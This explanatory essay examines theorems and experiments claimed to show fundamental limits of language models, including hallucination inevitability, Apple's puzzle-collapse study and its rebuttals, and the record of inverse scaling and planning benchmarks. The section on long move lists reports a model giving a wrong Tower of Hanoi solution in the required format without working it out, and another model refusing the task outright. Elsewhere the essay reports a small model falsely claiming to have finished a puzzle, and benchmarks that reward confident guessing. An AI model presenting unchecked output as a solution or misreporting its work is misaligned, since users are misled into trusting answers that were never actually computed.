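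Whether a deployed system meets the theorems' assumptions depends on how it is used. The one-pass theorems roughly describe a model that answers immediately, with reasoning off, but not a reasoning model that writes thousands of tokens before answering. Quanta Magazine's headline about chatbot software facing "fundamental limitations" omitted this distinction, although the article described how a chain of thought helps.

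Because the limit comes from a pass allowing too few consecutive steps, one remedy is to let the model take more. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers* tested this on problems that are hard to do in parallel, such as combining a long series of reorderings or squaring a number repeatedly. A chain of thought raised accuracy dramatically, especially for models with few layers. By the same reasoning, another remedy is to run the layers repeatedly before the model writes anything. Researchers were already using chain-of-thought prompting in 2022, and the theorems later explained why it worked.

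### "Hallucination is inevitable"

A hallucination is usually a plausible but false statement, such as an invented court case. *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) uses a formal definition suited to a proof. In its formal world, a function $f$ gives the one correct output $f(s)$ for every input string $s$, and a model learns from examples of inputs with their correct outputs. The model hallucinates with respect to $f$ if, however many examples it has seen, it still gets at least one input wrong.

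Their proof uses a diagonal argument, a method that Georg Cantor invented in the 19th century to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. The idea works with three models and three yes-or-no questions:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | **yes** | no | yes |
| Model B | no | **no** | yes |
| Model C | yes | yes | **no** |
| "Truth" | no | yes | yes |

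The bottom row reverses the bold answers, so model A is wrong about question 1, model B about question 2 and model C about question 3. With an endless list of models at every stage of training, and an endless list of questions, the same construction gives a "truth" that every model on the list gets wrong on at least one question. Each model will be wrong infinitely often if the true answer to the tenth question differs from the answers of all the first ten models, and likewise for every other question. Since a list can consist of a single model, for any given model there is a function that it gets wrong.

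The proof takes the models' answers first, then defines the truth to contradict them. This resembles an adversarially collected test set, on which a model scores near zero because the organizers chose questions it got wrong. Both methods guarantee errors but don't show how often models make them on other questions. The argument also applies to any computable method of guessing a rule from examples, not just neural networks, because a finite set of examples is always consistent with more than one rule. Web Directions' *The Problem with “Mathematically Proven” Claims About LLMs* points out that by this definition a pocket calculator hallucinates when it can't compute a function that grows too fast for it.

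Xu and colleagues conclude that hallucination "cannot be eliminated in the real world" because their formal world is part of the real one. This step is weaker than the proof, which shows that any given model would get some possible set of facts wrong, but not that the facts people ask about are such a set. The conclusion does hold for a model that has to solve every computable problem. For example, the list of all binary strings of length $n$ doubles with each extra character, so a model limited to polynomial time can't complete it, though few people would call an unfinished list a hallucination.

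Xu and colleagues call their main theorem "inapplicable" to a model that uses a search engine, a calculator or a code interpreter, because these tools provide information about $f$ from outside the training examples. Most major chatbots now have such tools. A model can also decline to answer any number of questions without hallucinating. Xu and colleagues add that the theorem does not explain errors on problems within a model's abilities. The invented court case is one such error, since a model could look the case up or decline to answer.

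Many readers still took the theorem to be about chatbots in general. In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) found the theorem and a similar result cited in a Wikipedia article and in a journalist's piece reporting that hallucinations "can't be stopped". The academic survey *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) is more careful, though it still calls the problem "innate". It mentions the formal world and concludes that developers should aim to reduce and manage hallucinations, partly with outside aids.

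*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) defends the practical relevance of impossibility theorems. Computer scientists have proved that no program can decide for every other program whether it will ever stop, and the paper argues that users naturally ask questions of this type, such as whether a particular loop will end. Users do ask such questions, but the proof only rules out a method that works for all programs. Most loops that people write are easy to analyze, and for a hard one "I can't tell" is an honest answer. Suzuki and colleagues treat mathematical questions that have no proof either way similarly. The correct response is that nobody can prove or disprove the statement from the usual axioms.

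### How often, and why

Suzuki and colleagues accept the inevitability theorem and even strengthen it, by constructing one truth on which every possible language model errs infinitely often. They then prove that enough good training data can make the probability of an error as small as anyone likes. The two theorems are compatible because an infinite set can have a tiny probability. Suppose a user picks a positive whole number, and the chance of picking $i$ is $(1/2)^i$. If a model errs on every number above $m$, it errs infinitely often, but the chance that the user picks one of those numbers is only

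$$\sum_{i=m+1}^{\infty}\left(\frac12\right)^i=\left(\frac12\right)^m$$

For $m=20$, that is less than one in a million.

The proof by Suzuki and colleagues uses an algorithm that memorizes training examples and returns an empty answer to anything new. Since long prompts are rare, it only needs to have seen nearly all the short ones. But there are about $4\times10^{28}$ strings of 20 characters, even with an alphabet of 26 letters and a space, so nobody could collect the data. The researchers acknowledge this and show that no algorithm can do much better under assumptions this weak. They also assume that the answers in the training data are correct and that its prompts follow the same distribution as users' prompts.

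Deployed systems therefore don't meet the optimistic theorem's assumptions either, and the theorem offers no practical way to eliminate hallucinations. It is still a good rebuttal because it shows that a diagonal argument can't explain why a chatbot gets a particular fact wrong. The explanation has to come from the data, the training or the limits on computation.

Some theorists have started to study how often errors happen, though their results still concern worst cases. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) considers a program that sees correct strings and must produce new ones, and allows it to keep making errors forever, up to a fixed rate. A higher permitted rate lets it handle more collections of languages, but for some collections every program can be forced to produce nothing correct.

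OpenAI's *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) explains hallucination through incentives, arguing that most benchmarks encourage guessing by penalizing uncertain answers. The paper describes asking an open-source model for co-author Adam Kalai's birthday, with instructions to answer only if it knew. The model gave an incorrect date in each of three attempts.

The arithmetic is simple. Suppose a test gives one point for a correct answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability $p$ of being right earns $p$ points on average, while admitting ignorance earns nothing, so guessing always pays. If each wrong answer cost a point, the average would be

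$$p-(1-p)=2p-1$$

and a model should answer only when it is more than 50% sure. A random birthday is right about once in 365 tries. It is worth guessing on the first test and a bad idea on the second. OpenAI's proposed remedy is to change the scoring of the main benchmarks instead of adding new tests for hallucination.

Futurism cited the paper as evidence of "fundamental limitations baked into its architecture" because the researchers wrote that accuracy would never reach 100%. But the same article reports that they rejected the idea that hallucinations are inevitable, since a model can abstain when uncertain. A model that answers 80 questions correctly and declines the other 20 has 80% accuracy and no hallucinations. The researchers also blame benchmark scoring rules, which aren't part of the architecture. OpenAI has an interest in blaming benchmarks, though, and it could reward its own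 models for abstaining without waiting for others to change their tests.

### *Hallucination Stations* and the headlines

Varin Sikka and Vishal Sikka's *Hallucination Stations* received little attention when it appeared as a preprint in July 2025. Vishal Sikka is a former chief technology officer of the software company SAP, and Varin is his son. Wired wrote about the paper in January 2026, and other outlets soon followed.

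The theorem is about tasks that need more computation than a transformer performs. For an input of $N$ tokens, each represented by $d$ numbers, standard attention takes on the order of $N^2\cdot d$ operations. The Sikkas conclude that if a prompt contains a task that takes on the order of $n^3$ steps or more, where $n$ is the size of the task, an LLM or an agent based on one will unavoidably hallucinate. Their one-paragraph proof relies on the time hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965. That theorem shows that some problems require at least a certain amount of computing time.

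But $N^2\cdot d$ is the amount of computation in one forward pass, which produces only one token. A reader called hwayne explained this mistake in reply to yonkeltron's forum post of *Hallucination Stations*. The paper's argument is like saying that a processor can't sort a list because it does only a fixed amount of work per clock cycle. A model that writes $T$ tokens runs $T$ passes, so its total computation grows with the length of its output. This is consistent with the chain-of-thought theorems, which had been available for more than a year. The Sikkas discuss reasoning models, but offer only their intuition that these models do not escape the limit.

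Counting operations this way can also mislead about a single pass. Multiplying two $n\times n$ matrices by the standard method takes $n^3$ multiplications, so it seems to exceed the limit. But a prompt that lists both matrices contains at least $2n^2$ numbers. $N$ is then at least $2n^2$, and the cost of one pass is at least

$$N^2\cdot d\ \ge\ 4n^4\cdot d\ >\ n^3$$

By the paper's measure, one pass performs more than enough arithmetic to compute the whole product. A model may still get the product wrong, but this theorem wouldn't explain the error.

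A narrower claim is still true. A short prompt can ask for a huge computation, such as the result of running a program for a trillion steps, and a model that has to reply in a single token can't in general get it right. Any system with a limited number of tokens will also run out of them on a long enough computation, just as any computer with a time limit will run out of time.

The Sikkas also argue that one agent cannot in general verify another's solution to a task this complex. hwayne replied that checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. For example, anyone can confirm the factors of a large number by multiplying them, even if finding them took a long time. Some answers are hard to check, such as a claim that a delivery route is the shortest possible, but that difficulty depends on the task and doesn't follow from the solver's running time.

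In their discussion, the Sikkas acknowledge that several LLMs working together can achieve more than a single LLM can, and they mention systems that combine LLMs with more rigorous methods. Vishal Sikka told Wired that the limitation applies to a "pure LLM", and that "you can build components around LLMs that overcome those limitations". These exceptions cover most agents that companies sell, because those agents can run code and use other software.

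Landymore covered the paper for Futurism in *AI Agents Are Mathematically Incapable of Doing Functional Work, Paper Finds*, and Gizmodo ran *AI Agents Are Poised to Hit a Mathematical Wall, Study Finds*. Both headlines left out the complexity threshold and the exception for added components, and Futurism's turned a claim about some large tasks into a claim about all useful work. Landymore's article included both qualifications, but the exception came near the end.

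*Hallucination Stations* overclaimed, as did journalists who covered it. Its theorem refers to "LLM-based agents" without excluding those that use tools, which is hard to reconcile with the exceptions in the discussion. Vishal Sikka also told Wired that "there is no way they can be reliable" and agreed that people should forget about AI agents running nuclear power plants, so a reporter who led with those remarks was repeating the author's own view. The case is unusual because the headline was too broad and the proof didn't support even the stated theorem.

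### Training a model on its own output

Other theorists have tried to prove that LLMs can't improve themselves. Zenil (2026), in *On the Limits of Self-Improving in LLMs*, modeled a series of models in which each one learns partly from text that the previous one wrote. If $P$ is the distribution of real data, $Q_t$ is the distribution of the current model's output and $\alpha_t$ is the share of real data, the next model learns from

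$$\alpha_t P+(1-\alpha_t)Q_t$$

Zenil argued that models inevitably degenerate as the share of real data in their training falls toward zero. They lose variety and drift from the truth, an effect that other researchers had observed in experiments and named model collapse.

The loss of variety comes from sampling. If a rare expression doesn't appear in one model's output, the next model has no examples of it and can't bring it back. Zenil measures variety as the chance that two randomly chosen outputs differ. In the simplest version of the model, where each generation copies the frequencies in a sample of $N$ outputs, that chance shrinks on average by a factor of $1-1/N$ per generation. The decline is certain, but it can be extremely slow for large samples. Over 100 generations, variety falls by about 63% with samples of 100 and by about 0.01% with samples of a million.

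A later version of the paper, under a new title, corrects some of the original claims. A shrinking share of real data does not by itself cause collapse. Suppose each model can copy its training distribution perfectly, and the share of real data is 1/2, then 1/3, then 1/4 and so on. The share goes to zero, but only $1/(t+1)$ of the original error remains after $t$ rounds, so the models still converge on the truth. If the shares are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, about half of the original error remains forever. Whether the models converge on the truth depends on whether the shares add up to infinity. Zenil also withdrew the claim that variety must fall by some fixed minimum amount each time.

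Web Directions quotes "AI Cannot Self Improve and Math behind PROVES IT!", a blog post about the paper's first version. That version already stated that the results don't cover all forms of self-improvement, and that systems with fixed rules or outside checks are exempt. But its full title also presented the paper as explaining why artificial general intelligence and the "Singularity" (runaway growth in machine intelligence) are not near, which invites a much broader reading than the theorem supports.

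Developers train current reasoning models by rewarding correct solutions to problems whose answers a program can check. The check uses a standard outside the model, so the training isn't a closed loop. The later version of Zenil's paper gives similar examples. A chess program can learn entirely from games against itself because the rules decide who won, and a model can learn from its own proofs if a proof checker rejects the invalid ones. In both cases, nearly all the training data can be synthetic.

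He argues that the difficult case is open-ended improvement, where the system would also have to improve its own tests. A researcher studying an unfamiliar physical process has to decide what to measure and which results are instrument errors, and no fixed score settles those questions. This concern is reasonable and fits the evidence that AI has recently advanced fastest in programming and mathematics. But it is about where good checks are hard to find, and the theorem doesn't prove that nobody will find them.

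### What the theorems are good for

Defenders of these theorems argue that a proof about an idealized system can show what a real one needs. If an added component or an outside check could break one of the proof's assumptions, it may be worth including.

| Limit | What takes a system outside the proof |
|---|---|
| One threshold unit can't compute XOR | Another layer of units |
| One pass of a fixed-bit transformer can't compute parity for inputs of any length | Intermediate steps written as text |
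| A model that learns only from examples can't learn every computable function | Search, databases, calculators, or declining to answer |
| Training only on the model's own output brings no improvement | Experiments, tests, proof checkers or new data |

This is the best case for such work, and history gives it some support, since layered networks and chains of thought both became central to AI. Xu and colleagues similarly conclude that LLMs should not make safety-critical decisions automatically without outside aids such as guardrails and human control. The advice is sensible, but measured error rates support it better than their theorem does, because the theorem would apply equally to an LLM that made one mistake in a billion decisions.

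An opinion piece in the Financial Express, an Indian newspaper, argues that tools don't solve the problem because the model still has to decide when to use them, and a model that doesn't recognize its own limits may never do so. That can happen, but no theorem here shows that it must, and developers can often make the decision themselves. They can run all generated code through tests, or send every proof to a checker, whether or not the model requests it. The objection is stronger for work such as legal advice or contract review, where no program can reliably check the result and someone has to measure how often the model fails to request help.

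Web Directions recommends asking what a theorem modeled, what it assumed, whether real systems meet the assumptions and whether the researchers themselves reject the strong reading. Those are good questions, but readers should also ask whether the proof is correct. The article advises them not to bother because it "almost certainly is". However, the Sikkas confused the computation needed for one token with that needed for a whole answer, and Zenil had to correct his own conditions for collapse. Readers who can't check a proof should at least look for replies from specialists and for a later version of the paper.

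## How one limitation paper was publicized and disputed: Apple's "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025 six Apple researchers made headlines by reporting experiments in which reasoning models failed completely on simple puzzles once the puzzles got large enough. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025) suggested that current approaches may be running into "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning". Within two weeks, a critic of LLMs had asked whether the paper was a "knockout blow", a joke rebuttal had gone viral, and a METR researcher had rerun part of the experiment. A Spanish team published a replication in July. The paper and the joke rebuttal both contained serious mistakes and were later revised, which makes it easier to tell which objections are valid.

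### Four puzzles and a collapse

Shojaee and colleagues turned to puzzles because mathematics benchmarks had given them an ambiguous result. On an older benchmark, models without reasoning did about as well as reasoning models when both could use the same number of tokens. Reasoning models led on a 2024 competition exam, and by more on the 2025 exam, which people had found easier. Either reasoning helps more on hard problems, or contamination had raised scores on the older tests. With puzzles, the researchers could increase the difficulty one piece at a time and have a program check every move.

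| Puzzle | Goal | Moves needed |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move $n$ disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one | $2^n-1$ |
| Checker Jumping | Swap $n$ red and $n$ blue checkers in a row with one empty space, only moving forward | $(n+1)^2-1$ |
| River Crossing | Get $n$ actors and their $n$ agents across a river in a small boat, never leaving an actor with another agent unless the actor's own agent is there | 11 for three pairs, rising roughly in line with $n$ |
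| Blocks World | Rearrange $n$ blocks from two stacks into one stack in a given order, moving only top blocks | Rises roughly in line with $n$ |

Shojaee and colleagues ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning on and off, DeepSeek-R1, and its non-reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-V3. Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size, with up to 64,000 tokens per attempt and no tools. Some experiments also included two settings of OpenAI's o3-mini and a smaller model derived from R1. A simulator checked each list of moves in order. One illegal move failed the attempt, but a solution could be longer than necessary. They call these frontier models and chose the main ones because users can read their chains of thought. Newer models were already available, including OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4, which a critic tested the same month.

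On small puzzles, the models without reasoning matched or beat the reasoning models and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on medium puzzles, and all the models scored close to zero on large ones. In Tower of Hanoi, the collapse began at seven or eight disks, which take 127 and 255 moves. In River Crossing, it mostly began at three pairs.

The reasoning models wrote longer chains of thought as the puzzles grew, until they neared the size at which they failed. Beyond that size they wrote less, although they mostly had plenty of tokens left. The drop was largest for o3-mini and smaller for Claude. Shojaee and colleagues see this drop as a limit on how much extra reasoning can help.

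"The Illusion of Thinking" also extracts the solutions Claude tried while working on each puzzle. On easy puzzles, Claude often found the right answer early and then explored wrong ones, which the paper calls overthinking. On medium puzzles it found the right answer late, and on hard ones it never did. The paper's example of overthinking is weaker evidence than the overall pattern. In it, Claude solves a two-disk puzzle and then goes over the same correct solution six times, but the prompt's description of the goal apparently omitted one of the disks, and at least two of the repetitions are about that omission.

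### From preprint to "knockout blow"

The blog Daring Fireball headlined its 2025 post on the paper "Apple Researchers Publish Paper on the Limits of Reasoning Models (Showing That They're Not Really 'Reasoning' at All)". The abstract it quoted was more cautious, ending by raising "crucial questions" about the models' "true reasoning capabilities". Shojaee and colleagues have since removed the words "crucial" and "true".

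In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, Gary Marcus, the critic who called METR's 50% success threshold a low bar, described the paper as "pretty devastating to LLMs". He thought it supported an argument he had made since 1998, that neural networks do well on data like their training data and break down outside it. He noted that a computer program had solved Tower of Hanoi in 1957, and concluded that the chances of models like Claude or o3 reaching artificial general intelligence "seem truly remote". He conceded that many people also fail with eight disks, but said that people invented computers to do such things reliably. He also expected LLMs to remain useful for coding, brainstorming and writing for at least a decade.

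Posts on X were even less cautious. VentureBeat's *Do reasoning models really think or not* quotes one claiming that Apple had "just proved" that reasoning models "don't actually reason at all" and only memorize patterns. Shojaee and colleagues observed failures on four puzzles but did not prove that such models cannot reason.

The most popular reply began as a joke by Alex Lawsen, a researcher at the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, who had Claude Opus write most of a short comment and listed it as first author. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, argued that the collapse came from the design of the experiment. 9to5Mac's *New paper pushes back on Apple’s LLM ‘reasoning collapse’ study* (2025) presented the comment as a detailed rebuttal. Kellogg (2025), in *Claude’s rebuttal to Apple’s recent paper went viral*, quotes Lawsen as later explaining that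 he had meant it as obvious satire, and that a researcher then told him conference reviewers regularly get submissions of about that quality. Marcus, in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, dismissed it as an "error-ridden joke". The comment did have errors, but one of its objections was right, even though Lawsen meant it as satire.

Lawrence Chan of METR published a more careful critique that week, after rerunning the Tower of Hanoi test and reading what the models wrote. By mid-June, Tech Brew's *Apple caused an industry stir with paper challenging reasoning models* (2025) mentioned "several rebuttals" under its headline. In *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, the programmer Willison (2025) thought the paper had attracted far more attention than it deserved because its title appealed to people who consider LLMs overhyped. Daring Fireball's *Seven Replies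 to the Viral Apple Reasoning Paper* (2025) passed on his comment nine days after the blog's first headline.

Marcus reported in *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper* that more than 150,000 people had read his first essay, a record for his newsletter, and the Guardian ran an adaptation. About 90,000 read his answer to the critics in its first few days. These figures are his own and cover one newsletter, so they can't show whether the criticism reached fewer people. The Decoder quoted Lawsen describing his comment as "going properly viral", and it also covered Chan's critique and later the replication. The replication had the best evidence on several of the disputed points, but it came out about a month after the headlines.

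### River crossings with no solution

Lawsen's best point was that some of the River Crossing puzzles can't be solved. Mathematicians had already shown that at most five pairs can get across if the boat holds three people. The paper's main text specifies a three-person boat for every puzzle with more than three pairs, and the tests included puzzles with six or more. A model that correctly answered that no solution exists would have scored zero.

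The models may not have been given a three-person boat. A reader of Chan's critique noticed that the appendix of the first version mentioned that boat only for puzzles of up to five pairs, which suggests that someone on the team knew larger groups needed a bigger boat. Chan agreed that this was the more natural reading, and that if the team had used a four-person boat, the puzzles were solvable and the error was in the description. In the revised paper, Shojaee and colleagues drop the puzzles with six or more pairs because a four-person boat changes the structure of the problem. They don't state which boat they had used.

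They argue that the loss doesn't affect their main finding, since most models already failed with three pairs, which a two-person boat can take across in 11 trips. Lawsen's comment contains no answer to this. The paper also shows Claude failing with two pairs. In its reasoning, Claude mistakes legal moves for violations three times, misses a real violation and ends with an invalid solution. The failure is more striking because, to show the answer format, the instructions included a correct solution to the two-pair puzzle, which Claude could have copied.

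These were failures of particular models, though. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on solvable River Crossing puzzles only, with ten attempts at each version. Gemini had little trouble with two-person boats, which can take at most three pairs across. The hardest puzzles for it were four and five pairs in a three-person boat. With a four-person boat, it reliably solved puzzles of up to 100 pairs. At least one reasoning model from the first half of 2025 could therefore solve small river crossings, so the failures of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and R1 don't support a claim about reasoning models as a class.

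The 100-pair result sounds more impressive than it is. With room for four, one pair can stay in the boat and ferry the others over, one pair at a time. Every actor then always has the right agent nearby, so no move can break the rules, and 100 pairs need

$$2\times100-3=197$$

crossings. The model only has to repeat a simple pattern without losing its place. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues explain the result differently. They write that more than five pairs in a three-person boat leave a broader range of solutions, although they had noted earlier that such puzzles have none. Their abstract also refers to "over 100 agent pairs", but they stopped at 100.

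Chan noticed that models did much better on the three-pair puzzle when he used its common names, "jealous husbands" or "missionaries and cannibals", than when he called the characters actors and agents. This favors the Apple paper, because such sensitivity to wording means that some of the successes probably come from solutions the models had memorized.

### Long lists of moves

Chan's rerun also found that the models sometimes failed the Tower of Hanoi because they didn't try to work out all the moves. With nine or more disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet would write that doing the task by hand took too many tokens, give the correct algorithm, and then produce a wrong list of moves without working it out. Claude Opus 4, in the chat app, regularly refused to try. Skipping the work takes less reasoning, which may be why the reasoning got shorter on the largest puzzles.

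The Decoder quotes Chan calling this "evidence of good judgment". An open refusal would show good judgment, but a wrong list in the required format is harder to defend, because a user who didn't check it would take it for a solution. His explanation also applies only from nine disks up, but the collapse had begun at seven or eight.

The objection about output limits is weaker. Lawsen estimates that a model needs about 10 tokens per move, so the list for eight disks takes about 2,550 tokens, or 4% of the 64,000 allowed per attempt. Lists for up to 12 disks fit. The first version of his comment put the limit at six or seven disks, which would have matched the collapse, but it wrongly assumed that models write out the whole list again at every step. He corrected it after readers pointed out the error.

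He now concedes that most models collapse "well before" the limit, and suggests that they stop early because they misjudge how much room they have. This explanation is close to Chan's and, like Chan's, doesn't account for the results at eight disks. Marcus grants that the researchers should have addressed the longest cases. The revised paper leaves out puzzles with more than 12 disks.

Lawsen also asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 for a program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves. He reports very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, though he could not afford enough trials for reliable statistics. The models can clearly produce the algorithm, perhaps because many copies of it are online, but writing it is a different task from carrying out its steps.

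Marcus treats these programs as a success for combining neural networks with symbolic code. Like Shojaee and colleagues, he compares the puzzles to a calculus exam, where software could produce the answers but the teacher wants to know what the student understands. The comparison is fair for judging what a model can do unaided, but it matters less to someone choosing an agent that can run code.

A smaller objection concerns Blocks World. Lawsen quotes a prompt that required the shortest solution, which can be far harder to find than a longer one, but the simulator also accepted longer ones. The prompt in the revised paper no longer has that requirement.

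### How small errors add up

A steep fall in scores can also come from a solver whose accuracy never changes. Suppose it gets each move right with probability $p$, whatever the size of the puzzle, and one wrong move ruins the attempt. Its chance of solving $n$ disks is

$$P_n=p^{\,2^n-1}$$

With $p=0.999$, the results are:

| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the list | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|---|
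| 5 | 31 | 310 | 97% |
| 6 | 63 | 630 | 94% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 2% |

The solver is as accurate on each move with 12 disks as with five, but a chart of these scores would look as if its reasoning had collapsed. It still has a real limit, because nobody could rely on it for thousands of unaided steps. Someone who saw it succeed 94% of the time with six disks might trust it with 12, and that risk is Marcus's most practical complaint about LLMs. He also asks why anyone would trust a model with molecular biology if it can't do Tower of Hanoi. That inference is much weaker, since many molecular biologists would make a mistake somewhere in 255 moves.

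The Apple results don't fit this simple model, however. Adding a disk doubles the number of moves and adds one, so under the model it roughly squares the chance of success. Marcus reads the paper's chart as showing that Claude solved fewer than 80% of the seven-disk puzzles. If the true figure was near 80%, Claude should have solved about 64% of the eight-disk puzzles, but it solved almost none.

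The first errors on eight disks also came early, typically around move 40 or 50. A solver that makes a mistake about once in 50 moves would solve five disks only 53% of the time, but Claude solved five almost every time, so the models evidently made more errors per move on bigger puzzles. Shojaee and colleagues conclude that the models don't apply the algorithm consistently. Alternatively, the shortcut Chan saw at nine disks may sometimes have begun at eight. Someone could check this by reading the chains of thought for the eight-disk failures.

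To test whether random sampling caused the collapse, Shojaee and colleagues also had R1 always choose the most probable token. R1 then collapsed at eight disks, whereas with the usual randomness it solved 18.2% of the eight-disk puzzles and collapsed at nine. Random sampling is therefore an unlikely cause, but the test doesn't rule out accumulated errors, because a model without randomness can still make a mistake every few hundred moves.

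Iman Mirzadeh, a co-lead author, told Marcus that the argument wasn't simply that models have limits. He stressed that giving them the algorithm for Tower of Hanoi hadn't helped at all. Chan's explanation is that the models already knew the algorithm and had trouble executing it for hundreds of steps. In reply, the revised paper reports the same experiment with Checker Jumping, a less familiar puzzle, and again finds no real improvement. But the algorithm in that prompt is a trial-and-error search that tries every possible move and backs out of dead ends. A model that followed it would still have to search, so the lack of improvement is weak evidence that models can't follow instructions.

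### Eight disks, a few moves at a time

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested whether output length explained the failures. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, giving it the resulting position before each new request, and made ten attempts at each size from three to ten disks. The Decoder reports that this worked reasonably well up to seven disks and failed from eight. The token limit and reluctance to write a long list can't easily explain that result. Accumulated errors still could, because eight disks require at least 255 legal moves however many prompts the researchers use.

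Gemini also used fewer tokens per request on puzzles that were too hard for it, although every request was for the same number of moves. This is evidence against the idea that reasoning gets shorter only because the answer would be too long. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues suggest that the model stops trying when it judges a puzzle unsolvable, but they infer this from token counts alone.

They then had two models take turns, which made the results worse. The pair began to struggle at four disks, a puzzle that takes 15 moves, and often moved disks back and forth legally without getting closer to the goal. Since a single model did better on the same puzzles, this failure came more from having the models take turns than from the difficulty of Tower of Hanoi.

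Small models fail earlier. In *BeyondBench* (2025), Qwen3-4B, run without a long chain of thought, first broke the rules at move 23 of a seven-disk puzzle. It reported finishing after 63 moves, the correct number for six disks.

Early reports suggested that other models could do better. Marcus mentions a report that o3-pro solved at least one of the Apple puzzles some of the time. A reader who commented on his first essay reported getting a correct solution for eight disks, along with code, from Gemini 2.5 Flash. Neither report has enough detail to show that the model solved the puzzle without running a program.

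All of these results come from models released by mid-2025, so anyone citing the collapse as a fact about current AI would need to rerun the test first. That would take little work or compute, because Dellibarda Varela and colleagues have published their code and prompts, and the move lists for ten attempts at eight disks total about 25,500 tokens.

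## How long reported limits have lasted

Researchers have retested several limitation findings more thoroughly than Apple's puzzle results, and some lasted much longer than others. In March 2025 leading models failed almost completely at writing proofs for a mathematics contest, but that result was out of date within four months. The reversal curse, reported in 2023, still appeared in new experiments in April 2026. If larger models overcome a weakness that nobody was working on, other weaknesses may well disappear the same way, but a model trained for one test may have learned little else.

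### Tasks on which bigger models did worse

In 2022 Ian McKenzie, Ethan Perez and colleagues ran the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. They chose 11 winners from 99 entries. In one winning task, called hindsight neglect, the model has to judge whether a person was right to take a bet. The prompt gives examples in which good bets win and bad bets lose, followed by a bad bet that happened to win. Larger models were more likely to call that bet a good decision, apparently because they had learned from the examples that winning makes a bet good.

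Jason Wei and colleagues at Google soon ran the 11 tasks on larger models, trained with up to five times as much computation as any in the contest. Scores still fell steadily with size on only four tasks. On six, they fell and then rose again, which the team called U-shaped scaling. They suggested that a medium-sized model is capable enough to pick up the misleading pattern that a larger one can ignore. GPT-4 later got the hindsight neglect questions right. In these cases scale alone reversed the trend, although extending the original charts would have predicted further decline. The four remaining tasks show that scaling models to that size doesn't remove every weakness.

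### Multiplication, planning and contest proofs

Extra training did surprisingly little to improve multiplication. After GPT-4 scored 4% on multiplying four-digit numbers in early 2023, Dziri's team trained the older GPT-3 on 1.8 million multiplication examples, including pairs of three-digit numbers and two-digit numbers multiplied by four-digit ones. GPT-3 then did very well on similar problems, Quanta Magazine reports, but was right only 2% of the time when multiplying a four-digit number by a three-digit one.

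Changing how a model reads numbers can work better. Tom Goldstein and colleagues gave a model extra information about the position of each digit and trained it to add numbers of up to 20 digits. It then added 100-digit numbers with 98% accuracy, compared with about 3% for a model without that information. Quanta's January 2025 article described such remedies as looking increasingly like short-term fixes. Developers have since relied on more general remedies, such as reasoning training and tools. A model that can run code doesn't need to multiply unaided, so for most users this limit no longer matters, even if it remains.

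In PlanBench, which Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues introduced in 2022, a model must list actions that reach a goal, and a program checks the list. GPT-4 solved about a third of the best-known tasks, which involve stacking blocks. The team then disguised the same tasks by replacing the verbs with unrelated ones, such as "attack" for picking up a block, and GPT-4 solved almost none. The logic hadn't changed, so GPT-4 had apparently relied on familiar descriptions of stacking blocks.

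In September 2024 members of the same team tested o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. It solved 97.8% of the ordinary tasks and 52.8% of those disguised with unfamiliar words, but only about a quarter of a set of longer problems. Memorized plans can't easily explain its success on the disguised tasks, so the new kind of training had improved planning in general. In late 2025 Augusto Corrêa, André Pereira and Jendrik Seipp found that GPT-5 did about as well on newly generated planning problems as LAMA, a strong conventional planning program. Disguising the names still lowered GPT-5's score. It would now be wrong to say that LLMs can't plan, but the sensitivity to wording that PlanBench exposed remains in a weaker form.

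Iman Mirzadeh, later a co-lead author of Apple's puzzle paper, led a 2024 study that found a similar weakness in school mathematics. GSM-Symbolic turns 100 word problems into templates so researchers can change the names and numbers. Another version adds a sentence that doesn't affect the answer. In one problem, a boy picks kiwis over three days, and the text mentions that five of them were smaller than average. Some models subtracted the five. The extra sentences lowered scores by up to 65%, and even o1-preview lost about 17 percentage points. Mirzadeh's team concluded that models imitate reasoning steps from their training data. But changing only the names and numbers barely affected the best models, so irrelevant information was the more serious problem for them.

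The shortest-lived result was on the USA Mathematical Olympiad. *Proof or Bluff?*, by Ivo Petrov, Jasper Dekoninck and colleagues, tested reasoning models on the six problems from March 2025 just after the contest, before the solutions could get into training data. Human experts graded the full proofs. At first every model averaged under 5%, but Gemini 2.5 Pro, which the team added shortly afterward, scored about 25%. Some models treated a pattern in a few small cases as a proof. Others boxed a final answer when the problem hadn't asked for one, a habit the team traced to training on problems with a single correct answer.

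In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad by solving five of its six problems. The models and the exam were both different, so this didn't repeat the earlier test, but it showed that LLMs could write contest proofs without a proof checker or other outside software. The earlier failure had come from how developers trained the models of early 2025. The earlier test measured those models correctly but poorly predicted how the models that came out a few months later would perform.

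### The reversal curse

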